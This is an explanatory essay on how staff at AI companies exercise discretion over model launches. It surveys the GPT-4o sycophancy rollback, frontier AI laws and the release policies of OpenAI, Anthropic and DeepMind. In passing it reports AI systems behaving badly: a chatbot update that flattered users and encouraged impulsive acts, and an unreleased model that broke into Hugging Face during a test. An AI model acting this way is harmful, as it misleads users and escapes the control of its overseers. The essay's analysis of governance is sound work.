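# How AI Company Staff Use Discretion in Deployment Decisions

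## What discretion means when an AI system is deployed

Discretion is the freedom to choose among permitted options when no rule dictates the choice. Staff at AI developers, the companies that build AI models, use it when they deploy a model. Deployment means putting a model into use, whether inside the company or among customers and the public, and includes later changes to who may use the model and how it behaves. Laws restrict what a developer may release, and several large developers also publish release policies, which are written rules on when and how they may deploy a model. These laws and policies don't cover every choice, so staff still have to decide whether a flaw that no test measures should stop a launch, which organisations should get a model early, and which lawful uses to refuse.

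OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such choice. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company released the update. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. The company concluded that the launch had been the wrong call.

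### The decisions that make up a deployment

The launch date is the most visible decision, and staff may have to make that decision more than once for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release, so employees can use a model well before any customer sees it.

Staff also set the default behaviour, which is how the model responds when nobody has given it other instructions. OpenAI publishes its intended defaults in a document called the Model Spec. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build applications on the model adjust its behaviour within those limits, and users direct the work within whatever room remains. In one of the document's examples, a user wants to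 compare job offers. The model may consider priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. OpenAI has conceded, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reported, that its current models do not yet fully match the document, so someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable at launch.

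Product features can change how the same model behaves in practice. For example, OpenAI found that memory of past conversations in some cases made the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update worse. Price and usage limits determine who can afford the model and how much they can use it. Selective access means giving a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to chosen organisations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which ties safeguards for the company's most capable models to thresholds of dangerous capability, includes identity checks, trusted customer relationships and special terms of use among the possible conditions for such access.

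Companies sometimes refuse uses that the law allows. OpenAI, for example, prohibits customers from using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. To enforce such prohibitions, staff review suspicious activity and can block a user or an organisation, sometimes permanently. The last decision is whether to withdraw a release. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it first changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night, then on the Monday began a full return to the older version, which took about a day.

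Some of these decisions affect far more people than others. A ban affects one customer, while a default affects everyone who never changes it, and most of those people will not know that anyone chose it.

### Three senses of discretion

The claim that staff "have discretion" over such matters is ambiguous. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three meanings of the word in an argument about judges. In the first, a person must use judgement to apply a standard. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has this kind of discretion because experience is hard to rank, but the order still binds him. In the second, no one else can overturn the person's decision, as with a baseball umpire. In the third, which Dworkin called strong discretion, the relevant authority has set no standard on the point, as when the sergeant is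 told to take any five soldiers he likes. Others can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of malice, but not for disobeying.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra illustrates the first sense. Under the company's framework, a model has critical cybersecurity capability if, among other things, it can find previously unknown flaws in secure systems with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. By 1 September the company had run more evaluations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Staff had a standard throughout, but they had to judge whether the evidence satisfied it. OpenAI expressly provides for "holistic judgment" at this step because a test score alone is not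 enough to decide.

The decision to launch is the clearest example of discretion in the second sense. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on whether to release a covered model and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse that decision, so it is final only within management. Whoever makes the decision can still get it wrong under the framework's standard, which requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

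Strong discretion is easiest to find in small decisions. If an update falls below every danger threshold and is otherwise ready, OpenAI's framework doesn't determine whether it should go out on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

The three senses are easy to confuse. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two such confusions among Dworkin's opponents. The legal realists, who stressed what courts actually do, inferred from the finality of a judge's ruling that it cannot be legally wrong. H. L. A. Hart, the leading theorist of law as a system of rules, inferred from the need for judgement in hard cases that judges deciding them go beyond the law. Dworkin thought the second inference failed because a judge who has to apply a standard is therefore bound by standards. Defenders of Hart still reject this argument.

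The same disagreement arises over the GPT-4o update. No launch rule determined how staff should weigh the testers' unease against good user ratings. On a view like Hart's, staff therefore had strong discretion and made a choice that turned out badly. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and on a view like Dworkin's, that standard bound the staff who approved the launch, and they misjudged what it required. OpenAI's later conduct fits both readings, since the company admitted a mistake and also wrote a new rule.

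### Who advises and who decides

Researchers usually supply the evidence about what a model can do. Safety staff look for dangerous capabilities and try to break the safeguards. Policy staff draft the rules on use, while lawyers advise on what the law permits. Product staff run user trials and plan the launch. Executives choose between these teams' recommendations or delegate the choice.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the sycophancy episode quotes a "model designer" and a "Head of Model Behavior" at OpenAI. The expert testers in that episode were also experienced model designers. They spent time with each new model to form an impression of it and could advise against a launch. In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that "we decided" to launch and did not name the person who had the authority.

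OpenAI has published a clearer chain of decision-making for its most capable models. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group has no power to "filibuster". Above management, a board committee oversees major releases. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The advisory group has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. Models outside the framework never enter this chain, and most ordinary updates fall outside it.

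This arrangement is specific to OpenAI and could change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was planning to rewrite it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In that article, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements. This hold gives safety staff more power than an adviser has, at least while it lasts. The same month, Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI preparedness team* described a dispute over whether one group of advisers still existed. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained.

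### Staff, the company and the people who label data

A company has discretion over whatever the law and its outside agreements leave open, and its staff have discretion over what the company then leaves to them. A company that the law leaves free to decide may still give its reviewers a strict checklist and no latitude, and OpenAI narrowed its own staff's choices after the GPT-4o episode without any change in the law.

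Limits on the company may give an individual employee very little guidance. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. That duty rests on the directors, so it gives little direct help to a product manager weighing a good user rating against a tester's worry.

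Labellers, who may work outside the company, also have latitude. To train a chatbot, developers collect pairs of responses to the same request and pay labellers to mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) called the labellers' freedom "alignment discretion" and tried to measure it. They took two public datasets of human choices, PKU-SafeRLHF and one from Anthropic, another AI developer. For each pair of responses, they had the model GPT-4o judge which response, if either, better fit each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty.

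Each pair of responses fell into one of three classes. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, so the labeller has nothing to decide. In a conflict, principles favour opposite responses and the labeller has to weigh them, which is close to Dworkin's first sense of discretion. Where no principle favours either response, the labeller's choice is unconstrained, much like the sergeant's choice of any five soldiers. Conflicts made up 15–20% of pairs. In consensus pairs, human labellers still chose the disfavoured response 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic dataset and between 14% and 20% of the time in the other dataset, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality.

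Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers held labellers to standards chosen afterwards. A labeller who seemed to defy all 21 principles may have had a sensible reason that was not among them. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness. When they tested GPT-4o as a labeller, it departed from the consensus in fewer than 1% of cases, but its own verdicts made up that consensus.

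A labeller chooses between two answers and has no say in whether the model is released. Staff decide how far labellers can use their own judgment. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers largely let labellers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, while OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. Staff also decide what other feedback to use in training and how much weight to give it. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

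### An invented case

Suppose a company has a chatbot update ready for launch. Safety staff have confirmed that it falls below every danger threshold in the release policy, and in a trial it raised user ratings by 4%. But testers say it agrees too readily with distressed users. When a user writes that all his friends have turned against him, it agrees warmly and does not suggest that he might have misread them. The testers cannot show how often this happens or whether it would harm anyone. A rival launches next week. The law permits the update, and no company rule determines what staff should do.

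The case resembles OpenAI's position in April 2025, except that these testers can name the fault. OpenAI later promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. The invented company has no such rule. If it did, staff would at least know that the testers' worry could be enough to block the launch.

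Without it, they could launch now and watch for trouble, with the old version ready to restore. They could also offer the update to volunteers first, or hold it back until the testers have something to measure. Delaying would give the rival an extra week and keep users from getting an update they appear to prefer. Launching would expose distressed people to a harm of unknown size. The 4% is less useful for this decision than it seems, partly because distressed users may be a small share of those who gave ratings. OpenAI also found that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, so some of the gain may come from the same fault that worries the testers.

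The executive with the final say can choose any of these options without breaking a rule. Whether she has strong discretion or is bound by a standard the company hasn't written down depends on what she owes her employer, the chatbot's users and the public.

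## What laws and company policies leave undecided

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none requires a regulator's approval before a launch. The laws make developers assess a set of severe risks, publish their methods and report serious incidents. The developer then decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to launch. Company release policies add detail but usually leave the final decision to the company's leadership.

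### What the laws require before a launch

The EU's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but it does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing it.

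A code of practice from July 2025 supplies some of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The signatory defines tiers for each risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains how much risk it considers acceptable. It may release the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. The chapter can therefore block a release, but the company writes the criteria for doing so. The EU's AI Office receives those criteria and a report on each model, so a company with very loose criteria would at least have to defend them.

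OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, shows how much those rules leave companies to decide. Its top tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Staff have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the company decides what is acceptable. It has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

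California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains their danger thresholds, their safeguards and how they review both before deploying a model. By launch, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

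Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not set the framework's thresholds. A company can therefore comply easily by writing a permissive framework, and it takes on more legal risk if it writes a strict one. That gives its lawyers a reason to advise against precise promises.

New York came closer to regulating the launch decision itself. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have judged whether a launch was reasonable, regardless of the company's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's approach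 of requiring publication and reporting.

### Who makes the final decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The framework sets a higher threshold for harm than the laws do. It defines severe harm as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026). A risk can therefore be catastrophic under California law and still fall well short of the harm that the framework addresses. Models with "high" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models with "critical" capability need them during development too.

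Samadi argues that such a framework turns judgement into a decision for which someone is accountable, though it "does not decide by itself". This helps inside the company, where the board can see who accepted which risk. It helps outsiders less, because OpenAI can redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property. Samadi concedes that readers may see the outcome without the evidence that led to it.

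In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the group will see.

The framework is also due for replacement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, suited the systems it was building. One reason was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Another was Astra's cyber capability. By mid-November OpenAI had apparently not published a new framework. Meanwhile, Constantin reported, OpenAI has made new monitoring mandatory for some training of its most capable models,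 which requires roughly 20% more computing. Staff therefore now work under some important rules that are not in the published framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They rely on a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. The policy has no formula for weighing the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some of the directors, normally learn of the decision after it has been made. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means, so the same person interprets the standard and helps to apply it. Staff who suspect a breach can report it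 to someone other than that officer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out a longer procedure. As Samadi describes it, early-warning tests come first. Staff then estimate the risk without safeguards, add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. If a model has reached a critical capability level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. The framework's February 2025 edition left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples. That wording leaves open which council decides if they disagree.

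### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 permitted deployment if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards for the relevant threshold in place. Even then, the policy allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that reduced the risk to "acceptable levels" if it could not introduce the safeguards immediately, and to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

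Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise with narrower ones. Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if others don't.

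The current policy requires Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

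Suppose instead that Anthropic and a rival are about to build highly capable models at the same time, and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic has no clear lead, and the rival cannot show that it has contained the risk, so neither duty to delay applies. The same is true if Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals, which, according to the policy, will often be the case. The temptation to launch early is probably greatest in a close race with uneven safety standards, yet the policy leaves the decision in such a race to the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

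They are not entirely free in such a race. If they justify going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals create most of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how the comparison affected its reasoning. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to halt development whenever it thinks fit.

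The case for the change depends on whether a pause by one company would reduce the total risk. If rivals would quickly fill the gap, Anthropic's reasoning has some force. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. It leaves open whether the update will do more good than harm, which depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI worries that others will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

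OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses, which let their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 edition of its framework that its use of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

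### A threshold that is hard to apply

Anthropic's duties to delay depend on how the company defines the threshold for automated AI research. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and can plausibly attribute much of the increase to automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers normally used three times as much computing power and made their methods three times as efficient each year, capability would grow ninefold a year, and doubled progress would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

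The normal rate is an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI, which no one can observe directly. In February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of this threshold, it conceded that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July text, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress holds steady. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify progress that is about to accelerate. That is sensible, but the company was still changing the definition while its models approached the threshold.

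METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the evidence somewhat differently. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

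Anthropic changed its position in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

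The difference may not matter much for the duty to delay, because the policy also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The November determination probably satisfies that half of the test. Anthropic must still judge whether it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Without such evidence, it has no duty to delay on that ground.

### Four kinds of gap

The frontier laws and the three companies' frameworks do not specify how long a user trial should last, what a model should cost or which country should get it first. Competition and discrimination law limit some of these choices. Within those limits, staff have what Dworkin called strong discretion.

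More often, the text sets a vague standard. "Acceptable" risk at OpenAI and a "strong argument" for safety at Anthropic both require judgement, though they still bind the people who apply them. OpenAI's rules on default behaviour also require judgement. CNA reported that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. When a user wants help with a risky plan, harm minimisation conflicts with human agency, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

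Vagueness has advantages, because a precise rule can be easy to check and still lead staff to do the wrong work. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that it had once finished three days late because its teams were improving the tests. It also found that the short interval made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing, so it extended the interval to six months. However, an outsider can tell that a test was three days late much more easily than that a safety argument was too weak.

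Some rules allow exceptions. The clauses about rivals are the most important, but there are smaller ones. For example, OpenAI reviews its safety report on its most capable models every six months, but will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

The last gap is harms outside the listed categories. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds harmful manipulation, but its examples are influence operations and election interference, which have little in common with a chatbot that agrees too warmly with a lonely user. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research on social effects. The flattering update in the invented case could therefore stay well below every danger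 threshold.

Other laws cover parts of the problem. The EU AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A regulator might also argue that a chatbot on which millions of people had become emotionally dependent posed a systemic risk to public health, but the Act has no measure of dependence to settle the question. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and extra protection for minors, but it doesn't limit how attached an adult may become. Criminal law forbids sexual material involving children, but companies largely decide whether their chatbots write erotica for adults. No list of catastrophic risks includes the disadvantage to a small firm whose larger competitor gets a powerful model months earlier.

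The table applies these distinctions to nine decisions.

| Decision | What the laws require | What company policy adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon | EU: assess and reduce the risk; signatories of the code release only if they find it acceptable. California: publish thresholds and follow them | OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk; Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections | Vague standard |
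| Use a powerful new model inside the company | California: the published framework must cover risks from internal use | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Vague standard |
| Set a chatbot's default behaviour | EU: no harmful manipulation | OpenAI's Model Spec sets out five values | Vague standard |
| Launch when a rival has weaker safeguards | No special rule about rivals | OpenAI may relax its requirements; Anthropic must delay in only two situations | Permitted exception |
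| Release an update that flatters users | EU: only the ban on manipulation and the general duty on systemic risk could apply | OpenAI has promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds to block a launch | Harm outside the lists |
| Add a feature that may make users emotionally dependent | California: duties on suicidal users and minors | OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests | Harm outside the lists |
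| Let adults generate erotic text | The frontier laws have no specific rule | Usage rules apply; the danger thresholds do not | Harm outside the lists |
| Choose which organisations get early access | The frontier laws set no order of priority | OpenAI may require identity checks and a trusted relationship | Harm outside the lists |
| Set the price and the length of a trial | The frontier laws set neither | The safety frameworks set neither | Silence |

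### Whether customers should have the final say

A bank or hospital that builds a model into its own work could fill some of these gaps by deciding what the model may do there. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that it should. The paper calls this arrangement "action-centered deployer sovereignty", in which the organisation that authorises a particular action and bears the consequences makes the decision about it. The alternative is "frontier-provider sovereignty", in which the developer has the decisive say because it understands the model's abilities and dangers best.

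Wang's main argument is that a developer may know that a model is good at writing software without knowing whether a change to a bank's payment system breaches a contract, needs a manager's approval or could disrupt thousands of accounts. The bank knows these things and will have to answer for the result. If the developer has the final say, it has what Wang calls "authority without consequence". But developers can see dangerous capabilities earlier than their customers, so Wang divides the authority. The developer decides whether a dangerous capability should be available at all, and the customer decides whether a particular action may go ahead.

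Wang finds support for this division in public guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and reads most of it as placing responsibility on the organisations that use AI. The EU places more of it on the developer, but its rules for high-risk systems will also require the organisations that use them to assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep records. The guidance shows that governments want these customers to share responsibility. It is weaker support for giving them the final say, since an organisation can have a duty to supervise a system without having a right to every use of it.

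Wang compares the two arrangements on six criteria, some of which favour the paper's own proposal, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. This method attaches a portable certificate of approval and evidence to each action. Two of the criteria are whether a system of control works across different vendors' software and whether it leaves a record that others can check later, and the method is designed to do both. The premise that customers bear the consequences is also only partly true. If a bank's AI system wrongly closes an account, the account holder suffers first, and the bank, which is the customer here, may never bear the full loss.

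The proposed division is least helpful for consumer products. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it was both the developer and, for most users, the organisation deploying the model. The division is also unclear in business sales. A developer that refuses to let a customer use its model for political lobbying is restricting a lawful use, and the ability to write a persuasive letter is not a catastrophic capability. Wang's account therefore seems to give the customer the better claim to decide, yet the developer still chooses what it sells and on what terms.

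## The view that staff should serve the company within the law

When a decision stays with the developer and no rule settles it, staff need to know whose interests to serve. One view is that an employee who prepares a launch works for the company's owners and should pursue their interests within the law, as an accountant or a salesperson would. On this view, legislators and courts protect the public, and customers who dislike a product can buy another.

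### Working for the owners

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of this view in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much profit as possible within the law and society's ethical customs. An executive who gives up profit for a social cause spends other people's money. Shareholders pay if the cause lowers returns, customers pay if it raises prices, and workers pay if it lowers wages. In effect, the executive levies a tax and decides how to spend it, as a government does, but voters did not elect the executive and cannot remove them.

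The argument applies at least as strongly to staff lower down. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If each of them applied personal values to customers' requests, one reviewer could approve a hospital's request and the next could refuse it. Staff may also be poor judges of the public good. Interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley "echo chambers" in which people sincerely believe they are working for humanity. She doubted that someone immersed in them would ask the right questions about public benefit.

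A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows why the lack of an election matters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Donald Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A follower of Friedman could object that a private company was limiting what an elected government may lawfully do. But on Friedman's view a seller may decline a sale, and because the refusal was company policy, the staff who carried it out were doing what their employer wanted.

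Friedman accepted that employees may act on their conscience by giving their own money to a cause or by resigning from a company whose work they think wrong. While they stay, they should not use their position to pursue aims that the owners don't share. They also owe the owners candour, so a product manager who hides a tester's warning from the chief executive fails in that duty.

On this view, what staff should do depends on what the owners want. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that managers should serve shareholders, but that shareholders care about more than money. Many would accept a lower return to avoid a serious harm, especially if the company can prevent it far more cheaply than they could repair it later. For example, someone with shares in an AI developer may also own a business that criminals could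 attack with the developer's model. A manager who delays a dangerous launch may therefore be doing what the owners want, but will have to guess unless they vote on it.

### Correcting products after release

Friedman's division of labour works only if something outside the company deals with harmful products. Competition does some of this, particularly where the buyers are businesses. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer in this position has good reason to fix a fault that one of those customers notices.

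Defenders of early release add that companies learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory. OpenAI made this case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand and adapt to AI systems. Delay can also do harm by keeping a useful product from people who would benefit. The flattering GPT-4o update gives some support to the argument about learning from real use, because OpenAI recognised the fault only after release.

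The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may similarly discover some of a model's capabilities only after deployment, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. The owners therefore have a financial reason of their own to test carefully.

Learning from release works best when harm appears quickly and the company can reverse it. A chatbot's excessive praise is easy to see in screenshots and easy to reverse, but a company can't undo a cyberattack that its model helped to carry out. Anthropic also concedes that regular use of its products could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that nobody fully understands yet. If these effects take years to appear, the company will have replaced the model many times before it can learn from them.

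Competition can also reward companies whose chatbots agree too readily with users, because users may prefer such a chatbot and can't easily compare its advice with the advice they didn't get. Kreps similarly worried that AI companies, which have become more cautious about answering dangerous requests, might loosen their restrictions if they face more competition from open Chinese models that answer almost anything.

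### The cost of a launch to other people

Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm, and a delay costing the company $2 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 million, so delay is cheaper for society as a whole. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of any harm, its own expected loss from launching is $1 million, which is less than the cost of delay. Staff who serve the owners faithfully would therefore launch, making the company $1 million better off at an expected cost of $4 million to other people.

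The delay would cost $2 million and the harm would cost $500 million, so society gains from the delay if the chance of harm is above 0.4%. The company would pay at most $100 million for the harm, so it gains from the delay only if the chance is above 2%. Between those two figures, a company that considers only its own costs will launch when it should wait.

Launching would be better if the delay also deprived users of benefits worth $4 million, because the total cost of delay would then rise to $6 million. Staff rarely know whether a risk is 1% or 0.3%, and those who want to launch have a motive to believe the lower figure.

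Legal liability could correct the company's decision without making it pay for all the harm. In the original example, the company would delay if it expected to pay more than 40% of the $5 million harm, because delay would cost it $2 million. Courts could also raise the damages. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that if victims win compensation in only one case out of five, awards of five times the harm restore the right incentive. The company would then expect to pay the full $5 million.

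Courts have begun to apply this kind of law to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, and the new rules are due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The ruling and the revised directive should both increase the share of harm that developers expect to pay for.

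It is still hard to prove that an AI system caused harm, especially when the harm came about through someone's own choices. A man who breaks with his friends after a chatbot takes his side against them would struggle to show that he would otherwise have kept them. Even if he could, the loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit. Thousands of people could suffer this way without costing the developer anything in court.

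Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that a company has too little reason to take care if the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. A start-up worth $100 million could bear at most a fifth of a $500 million loss, even if every victim won in court. Higher damages would make no difference, because it couldn't pay them. Compulsory insurance can help with moderate losses, because insurers charge more for risky behaviour. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of the whole insurance industry.

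### Heath's stricter version

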